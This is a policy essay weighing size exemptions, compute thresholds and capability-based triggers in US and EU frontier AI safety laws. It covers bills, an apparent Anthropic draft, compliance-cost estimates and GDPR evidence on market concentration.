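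Because so few startups could have crossed the threshold, the campaign's better argument was about the models startups build on. Many startups adapt open-weight models, which in 2024 often came from Meta. The committee assured open-source developers that they would need a shutdown switch only for copies they controlled. But developers would still have had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models, and startups far below the threshold would then have been unable to build on them.

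The bill also contained some help for startups. It would have required companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and would have barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did trade associations backed by large technology companies, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Their opposition makes it hard to see the bill as favoring incumbents. A company may oppose a rule that would hurt its competitors even more, if the rule is expensive enough. Still, supporters and opponents of the bill did not divide by company size.

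In August 2024 the bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that removed the proposed agency, dropped criminal penalties for false statements and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

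Newsom's veto gave Little Tech the result it wanted, but partly for the opposite reason. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is an argument for covering more small developers. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which is much closer to Little Tech's view. His veto message therefore supports regulating use, but not exempting developers for being small.

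### Opposition to SB 53 despite the exemption

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, met many of the objections to SB 1047. It doesn't require licences or audits or let the state block a model, and developers with revenue of $500 million or less must provide little more than a basic report and notice of serious incidents. Anthropic praised the bill for sparing startups and smaller companies, which it said were less likely to develop powerful models.

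Andreessen Horowitz still objected to the law after it was signed. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the law made some thoughtful allowances for startups, but said that regulating how companies develop AI was a mistake that could squeeze startups out and entrench the largest firms.

McCune's objection is weaker against SB 53 than it was against SB 1047, because SB 53 requires so little of small developers. It makes more sense as a worry about precedent. Once a state has a law on model development, a later legislature can lower the threshold or add duties by amending a few lines, and other states may copy the law with lower thresholds. Illinois has since added audits, though only for the largest developers. Investors also have to think further ahead than most companies do, because a startup that succeeds will eventually lose its exemption. This helps explain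 why Andreessen Horowitz has pressed for a single federal law that would override state rules on model development.

In October 2025, Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve its own interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by pointing to SB 53's revenue exemption, and added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a fair answer for companies that buy access to Claude, but it applies less to the few that want to train a rival model.

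### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft does not name Anthropic, but the company has since acknowledged it. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* said the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June.

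The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the figure in the state laws and a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which EconoTimes puts at about 10^27 operations. Sacks objected to the threshold in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

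Whether Sacks is right depends on whether the draft also considers a company's size. Rijo reports that it does, with two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations is a frontier developer, and the revenue test separates the large developers from the rest. The proposals behind the draft were narrower. Anthropic's policy would apply the rules only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, leaving out smaller developers altogether.

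The difference shows up in a startup that has trained its own model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $30 million, and earns $20 million a year:

| Proposal | Compute test | Test of money | Where the startup falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Outside |
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Outside |
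| Anthropic's policy, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue and spending, for the heavier duties | Outside |
| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | More than 10^25 | Revenue of $500 million, for the upper tier | Lower tier |

So Sacks has identified a real problem, because the draft covers a kind of company that the other proposals don't. But "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. The upper tier applies only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and the lower tier only to those that train very large models, which most startups don't do. The lower tier's effect depends on what it requires. If it required no more than California does of its smaller developers, a startup that could fund a $30 million training run could easily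 handle the paperwork.

The word "eventually" makes his claim more plausible, because some startups grow very fast. Anysphere, founded in 2022, makes the coding tool Cursor and trains some of its own models. In November 2025 it said it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. A company like that could reach the upper tier as soon as one of its models crossed 10^25 FLOP, even if the model was well behind the frontier. More companies will reach that tier as computing gets cheaper, unless lawmakers raise the compute figure. A simple remedy would be to use Anthropic's own size test to decide which developers the bill covers at all, as Anthropic's policy does, and to review the compute figure every year or two.

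Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is weaker, because capable models don't all need that much compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Both a 10^27 threshold and the 10^26 threshold in the state laws would miss those models. The 10^25 threshold therefore binds Anthropic products that a higher one would not, which weakens the claim that the company chose it purely to burden its rivals.

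### Criticism from the other side

Anthropic's most detailed response to the leak mainly addressed critics who thought the draft was too weak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's policy into legislative language, which congressional offices had wanted to see. He also defended the draft's limits on blocking models and on state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

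Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill reads like the company's "business interests winning out". Evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had a different name when it sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

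Safety advocates and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of serving itself, but the advocates object that the government could do too little to a large laboratory, while Sacks objects that the bill would cover too many small ones. These complaints could both be correct, because a bill with light duties and a low threshold would suit a large company well. The duties would cost it little, and its smaller competitors would have to meet some of them too.

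*Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, develops this suspicion. It argues that companies already at the frontier could adapt most cheaply, while later entrants would have to build safety teams, hire evaluators and set up reporting all at once. Government buyers might also copy the bill's requirements into their tenders, which would favour a company with Anthropic's reputation for safety. Huxiu thinks only five companies currently meet both tests in Anthropic's policy: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This is probably an undercount, since Amazon also trains large models and spends well over $1 billion on AI, but even ten companies would be a very small share of those in Silicon Valley.

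### Who pays for the argument

The investors behind Little Tech have money in some well-funded laboratories. Andreessen Horowitz has backed OpenAI and xAI, and it led a 2025 funding round of about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff had founded months earlier. A laboratory like that can afford a training run well above 10^26 FLOP while it still has little revenue, so it would be exempt under a revenue test but might not be under a spending test. Its investors therefore have a stake in both what the threshold measures and how high it is.

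Andreessen Horowitz is also one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate its spending with candidates). The group launched in August 2025 and said it raised $125 million that year. Another major donor was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, so the largest fund on Little Tech's side of the argument relies heavily on wealth from one of the biggest AI labs. One of the super PAC's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

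On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The first figure is a year's total from several donors and the second is a single gift, so they aren't directly comparable. Some of the advocacy groups also have indirect links to Anthropic. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. The center has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

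Anthropic's commercial interest is at least as direct as Andreessen Horowitz's. Huxiu reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had 41% of business AI subscriptions, slightly more than OpenAI, and suggests that a predictable federal law would reassure investors before the company went public. A startup that trained a good model cheaply would be a bigger threat to that position than to Andreessen Horowitz, which might own part of the startup.

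## The case for triggers based on what a model can do

A startup that trained a very capable model cheaply could avoid nearly every trigger discussed so far. It might have little revenue, modest spending, few customers and a training run below the compute threshold. Supporters of a capability trigger would instead base the rules on what the model can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so regardless of who built it, so they see no reason to exempt a small developer. The main difficulty is that someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

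### Why a developer's size might not matter

Lawmakers already describe the harms they fear by what a model does. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the bill defines catastrophic risk by much the same dangers as California's law, such as help with weapons. A company of any size could build a model that poses these dangers, but the bill assigns its heavier duties based on revenue and spending. A capability trigger would instead use the list of dangers to decide which companies have those duties.

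The mismatch is greatest in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. A laboratory with a very large model and no sales wouldn't be a frontier developer under the draft, though California would still require a basic report from it.

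Safety organisations have pressed for tests of advanced models more than they have campaigned against revenue exemptions. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode, asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models. The letter doesn't mention the size of the developer. The signatories may well think that no dangerous model should go untested, but some of them have accepted exemptions in practice, as Encode did when it co-sponsored California's SB 53.

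The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, would go much further. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those from 10^22 FLOP. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, runs at those thresholds would cost about $1 million and $10,000, respectively, so the limits would reach many university laboratories. MIRI's reason for such low thresholds is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability requires. This is usually an argument for using capability triggers instead.

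### The technical criticism of compute tests

The best-known early criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether a model's risk changes once its training passes a certain amount of compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that the compute thresholds then in use were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

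Scaling laws forecast a model's average error fairly well, but a regulator wants to know whether the model can do something specific, such as find an unknown flaw in a power company's software. Two models with the same average error can differ a lot on that task because of their training data, later training and access to tools. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, likewise argues that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

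Hooker suggested thresholds that change as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. She didn't propose replacing compute with a single test of danger, so her essay is better evidence against a fixed compute test than for any particular capability trigger.

People who want less regulation have used similar evidence. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that startups, universities and most Chinese companies already have strong reasons to get more out of less compute, and that a threshold gives the largest developers the same incentive. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, lawmakers can test more models or regulate companies or users instead of models, and the criticism of compute thresholds doesn't show which response is best.

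### How a capability trigger would work

A workable capability trigger has three steps. First, a low-cost screen identifies which developers must test their models. Those developers, or an outside evaluator, then run an evaluation that the law or a regulator has defined in advance. If the result is above a set level, the developer must follow the frontier safety rules.

The evaluation has to measure something specific, such as how much a model helps people who lack expertise, because a regulator can't measure "dangerous in biology." Suppose 50 people try to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another 50 try with only a search engine. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. A law with a 15-point threshold would seem to cover that model.

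With groups that small, however, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. Groups four times as large would halve the margin but cost about four times as much. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who loses when the result is unclear. If the regulator must prove that the effect is above 15 points, a developer gains by running a small, inconclusive test. If the developer must prove that it is below 15, a startup that can't afford a large test will find it hardest to clear its model. The second rule is safer, but it brings back the burden on small developers that size exemptions are meant to relieve.

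The regulator also has to specify which tools the model can use, how long it can work on a task, and how hard the testers should try to get around its safeguards. A model that fails with one attempt and no internet access may succeed with a hundred attempts and a set of hacking tools. For an open-weight model, the test should probably also account for fine-tuning, which users can do after release.

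Writing such definitions can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies had to report. The institute also warns that evaluations of the most severe AI risks depend on methods that don't exist yet.

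The federal bill closest to this design is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above that threshold would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines a developer by its activities, which include designing, owning or substantially modifying an advanced system, or even just taking steps to start a training run.

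The bill mostly leaves the last step for later. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing or a new agency. Gathering evidence first makes sense when nobody knows where to set the level. But a screen of 10^26 operations is too high if the main worry is a dangerous model trained with little compute.

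### The circularity objection

Critics object that a capability trigger is circular. If only developers of dangerous models have to test them, a developer has to test its model to find out whether testing was required. A developer that preferred not to know could skip the tests and truthfully report that it had no evidence of danger. The law therefore has to require some testing from developers whose models turn out to be harmless, which will be most developers.

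One reply is to use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best tools currently available, and Heim and Koessler would also use one as a first filter. Because crossing the threshold would lead only to a test, lawmakers could set it well below the point where they expected danger. That would still mean a lot of testing, since Kumar and Manning's forecast allows for about 300 models above the EU's threshold within a few years.

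Another reply is that a public benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks that anyone can run, could screen models first. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark costs $5,000 per model and a full evaluation costs $500,000. Fully evaluating 300 models would cost $150 million. Running the benchmark on all of them and fully evaluating only the 40 with the highest scores would cost $21.5 million. The saving would be large whenever the benchmark costs much less than the full evaluation.

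The benchmark would miss any dangerous model with a low score. A model trained mainly on biological data might do badly on a general test and still be good at designing viruses. Developers could also train a model to score badly on purpose. Those with a product to sell have a reason not to, because customers look at public benchmarks, but a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use doesn't have that reason. Using both screens, and fully evaluating any model that triggers either one, would catch more dangerous models than using one.

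A benchmark still comes too late for precautions that must begin before training. A law could require strict security for a developer's next model if its previous one came close to the dangerous level. That would work for an established company, but a new laboratory has no previous model to test, so planned compute is probably the only practical warning.

### Whether a compute line protects smaller models

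In June 2026 Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed publicly about this use of compute. Achiam criticized standards based on training FLOP, and Shavit defended them as protection for smaller models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an older Transformer essay that resurfaced in the exchange, also defends compute thresholds, calling them the best tool available for reducing the burden of AI regulation. It responded to people who had agreed with Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 that lawmakers should perhaps look at a system's actual risks regardless of its cost or compute.

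In Shavit's view, a compute threshold mainly benefits the developers below it, because they know before training that they won't have to test anything, hire an evaluator or argue with a regulator. If the law were based only on capability, any developer might have to show that its model was harmless, which would be much harder for a ten-person company than for Google. A capability test could therefore be worse for startups than the compute tests that some people oppose for burdening them.

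This is a strong argument for having some compute line, but it doesn't show that the line should be at 10^26 FLOP. Exempting developers below the line is justified only if their models are fairly harmless, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26. A lower line would exempt fewer developers, but still almost every startup.

A rule can use a capability trigger and still exempt small companies. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define the companies it covers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending, and would exclude startups. Evaluation performance would help determine which large companies were covered, but a startup would remain exempt even if its model were dangerous.

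### Case-by-case review in the United States

The US government began selecting models by capability in 2026 without publishing a threshold. The June executive order, which uses classified tests of cyber abilities, was formally voluntary. As Just Security notes, it disclaims mandatory licensing and doesn't invoke a statute that would permit such licensing.

Within days, the government went well beyond a voluntary framework and, on 12 June, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to an October 2026 analysis by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers, and the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic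 presumably withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

Some observers doubted that capability was the real reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude, and called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI agreed to offer the models at first only to a few government-vetted organisations, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply singled out. Still, OpenAI received its request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that were already on sale.

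The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect created a compulsory approval system, and Lawfare also calls the outcome a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to make it public.

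In these cases the government appears to have acted because of what the models could do, and nobody has suggested that revenue or training compute played a part. But the system has no public screening test or fixed threshold, so a developer can't tell in advance whether its next model will be held back. That is bad for a large company and worse for a startup with a few months of money left. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

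Unpublished rules may also favour small developers by accident. Officials tend to examine the models they have heard of, and both companies they stopped in June were among the most prominent in the world. They might not notice an equally capable model from a little-known laboratory until after its release. A public rule requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to report its test results would make that less likely.

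### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two federal proposals would give government review of dangerous models a basis in law. One of them, the MONITOR Act, was introduced by Senator Adam Schiff of California on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the administration's current approach. Independent organisations would do the testing.

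Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI would have to measure capabilities repeatedly during development to enforce those bounds.

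Under both bills, test results would determine what a developer may do with a model. It is less clear whose models would be tested. Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no definition of a covered model for either bill and mentions no exemption for small developers. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers only to "frontier models" and "frontier labs", and Beyer adds that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

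In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at all companies. Taken literally, that would rule out a size exemption. But he had just praised the biggest AI companies for asking for regulation, so he may only have meant that monitoring shouldn't be optional.

The number of qualified testers may determine how well these rules work, however the law defines its terms. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations in which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The SAFE AI Act would need even more testers, because it also covers internal use. If testers had to examine every startup's models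 as thoroughly as OpenAI's, they would have less time for OpenAI's, so even a law without a size exemption would need a good way to select which models get full testing.

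## Do exemptions help challengers compete?

Supporters of revenue tests, antitrust writers and startup investors all claim that frontier duties burden small developers more than large ones, and that exempting small developers therefore helps them compete. The arithmetic behind this claim is sound, but the few available estimates suggest that above the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, compliance costs little compared with the training run.

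### The same cost for three companies

Suppose writing a safety framework, assessing risks and reporting to the state costs any developer $1 million a year, and adding an outside audit and more staff brings the total to $5 million. These figures are invented but not far from the estimates below.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue if duties cost $1 million | Share of revenue if duties cost $5 million |
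|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2% | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The smallest company pays 200 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. That ratio would be the same if the duties cost $100 a year, so it doesn't show that the burden matters. The table probably exaggerates the gap, because a company with more models and customers has more risks to assess.

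Revenue isn't a very good measure of what a young lab can afford, because the lab mostly spends its investors' money. A company that has $50 million in revenue and has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has probably spent about $100 million on that training run. If its budget for the year is $200 million, $5 million in compliance costs would equal 10% of its revenue but 2.5% of its budget.

A fixed cost doesn't rise with each new customer, so it gives a challenger little reason to charge more. It affects competition mainly if it keeps a company from entering the market or uses up money that a struggling company needs to survive.

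### What the duties cost

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of what SB 53 costs the companies it covers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to public bodies, such as the Labor Commissioner's enforcement of the whistleblower rules. The EU's code of practice gives no figure either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The best available evidence is four cost estimates for similar rules.

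The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what it would cost to comply with the European Parliament's strict draft of the EU's rules. For each model, it assumes five extra staff for at least three months, all on San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were then considering, so a low estimate would have helped its case, but it chose assumptions that should raise the estimate.

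The US Commerce Department made the second estimate for a rule it proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of the largest models to report to the department every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates this as 333 hours per company and notes that three trade associations called the total far too low. The highest figure he quotes, up to $815,500 a year per company, comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments business.

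In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act and guess how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. That version still included audits, and Rinehart opposed it. The method is weak, and he calls his earlier estimates of this kind "heroic".

The fourth covers audits like those Illinois now requires. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) guess at prices for different levels of scrutiny and say their guesses are very uncertain. They support audits, and some of them work for organisations that might carry out audits.

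| Source | What it prices | Cost to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Draft EU duties, per model | About €0.8 million at 10^24 FLOP, €1 million at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26 |
| Commerce Department | Quarterly reports to the government | 333 hours a year, or about $34,000 |
| Rinehart | New York's earlier bill | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year ($108,000 to $283,000), then 280 to 1,600 hours a year ($28,000 to $161,000) |
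| Brundage and colleagues | An outside audit | $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic one, $1 million or more for a closer one, and several million a year for the most thorough |

The dollar figures value each hour at $100.61, the wage for lawyers in a Californian cost assessment that Rinehart cites. Outside specialists can charge much more. At $395 an hour, the market rate he gives for a contract software engineer, the highest estimate of 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million.

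On these figures, a developer that released one model of 10^26 FLOP a year and bought a $1 million audit would spend roughly $2.5 million on compliance. The training run would cost about $100 million, a figure that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also uses. Full compliance would add about 2.5% to that cost. The revenue exemption saves a small developer somewhat less, because exempt developers must still publish the basic report and disclose incidents. Probably few companies could afford the run but not the compliance work.

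The Future Society's headline figure is even lower, with the duties costing 0.07% of investment for a 10^26 model. But that investment is almost €2 billion, mostly for buying all the chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse for later models. The duties cost about 1.5% as much as renting the hardware for a single run.

At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the duties would still cost about €1 million, but renting the chips for a training run might cost only $8 million to $17 million, so compliance would add roughly a tenth. The European Commission has put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros, which would lower the share to a few percent. Even at that estimate, a size exemption would save a small developer a larger share of its costs in the EU, which has no such exemption, than in the US states that have one.

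### Why the true cost could be higher

The four estimates include little for security. The EU requires it directly, while the state laws mostly leave it to the developer's own framework. Protecting against a foreign intelligence service could easily cost more than all the paperwork.

The estimates also leave out work that the largest companies already do. The Future Society counts five staff on top of an existing team that attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, made a similar assumption when he wrote that it would not require many changes from most AI companies. A new laboratory may have no testing team and would have to build one. At a laboratory with 40 engineers, five people would be an eighth of the technical staff for three months.

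The price of an audit is especially uncertain because hardly anyone sells one yet. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. While qualified auditors are scarce, they can charge a lot, and they may choose to work for OpenAI rather than for a startup. The Future Society expects outside evaluation to become more systematic as the market matures, much like product testing. That would probably make evaluation cheaper.

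Delay could cost developers more than any of these fees. A laboratory that spends $100 million a year spends over $8 million a month, so a one-month wait for an evaluator would cost more than the audit. The state laws don't make developers wait for approval before a release, but a licensing rule would.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports much higher industry estimates, in which compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system. The number probably comes from a 2021 study that, according to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), put the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to 17% of a system's total expense. In 2021 the proposed Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so the study can't have measured the cost of frontier duties. For a $100 million training run, 17% would be $17 million, several times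 the highest total the other estimates support.

Training costs are rising for challengers at the frontier and falling for those that only want to match an older model. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run. By contrast, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million to replicate in 2026. A $1 million duty would hurt a developer with that kind of budget, but $5 million buys only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute thresholds for frontier duties in both the EU and the states. The compute test therefore already exempts this developer from those duties, even without a revenue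 test.

That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper. Once a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $10 million, compliance at $2.5 million would add a quarter to that cost, and the revenue exemption would be worth much more.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

No frontier safety law has been in force long enough to show how it affects competition. The closest natural experiment is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It applies to businesses of almost any size that handle personal data, so it gives some idea of what happens when a law covers both small and large firms.

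Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology vendors, which place advertisements, load content and measure how many people visit. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and websites that faced larger potential penalties dropped more vendors.

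*Privacy and Market Concentration*, the published version of the study, finds that concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mostly among those that use personal data. Vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained market share. Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

This is decent evidence that a law without exemptions can strengthen the largest firms, at least for a while. It is less clear that an exemption would have prevented this. Johnson and colleagues say privacy law could hurt competition because large vendors have more resources for compliance, and because business customers may prefer large vendors for their better products. An exemption would address only the first problem. A website that is liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data may still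 drop a small vendor that the law exempts, perhaps sooner than one that has to comply.

The second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found much larger effects. It used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the study's model of how developers decide whether to launch an app and how users choose among apps, the law reduced the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run. Users also benefited because the surviving apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

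A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. The study has no control group, so it can't show how many apps would have left anyway. The reply says the study also lacks a key variable. Other changes in the Play Store around May 2018 might explain the exits better. The criticism seems fair, and it makes the one-third figure unreliable, though it doesn't show that the law had no effect.

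Even if the figure were right, an app developer is a poor stand-in for a frontier laboratory. Many apps are made by one or two people. If an app earns $2,000 a year and compliance costs $1,000, its developer might well give up. The state frontier laws apply only to companies that have started a training run costing about $100 million, and compliance costs a few percent of that. The GDPR also restricted what many apps and vendors sold, advertising based on personal data, while most frontier duties require documents and tests. The app study is better evidence against a very low compute threshold than for exempting low-revenue companies above a high one.

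### A formal model of who bears the rules

Economists can also examine the question by modeling how profit-seeking companies respond to rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator and two companies. One company, the generalist, makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it for a use such as medical screening.

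The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it, and the specialist can then make it safer. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that earns money, and profits are:

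generalist's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the model's safety when the generalist finishes, and β₁ is the safety of the final product. δ is the generalist's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

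Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. With no rules, each company adds safety until the next bit costs as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5.

| Rule | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
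| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

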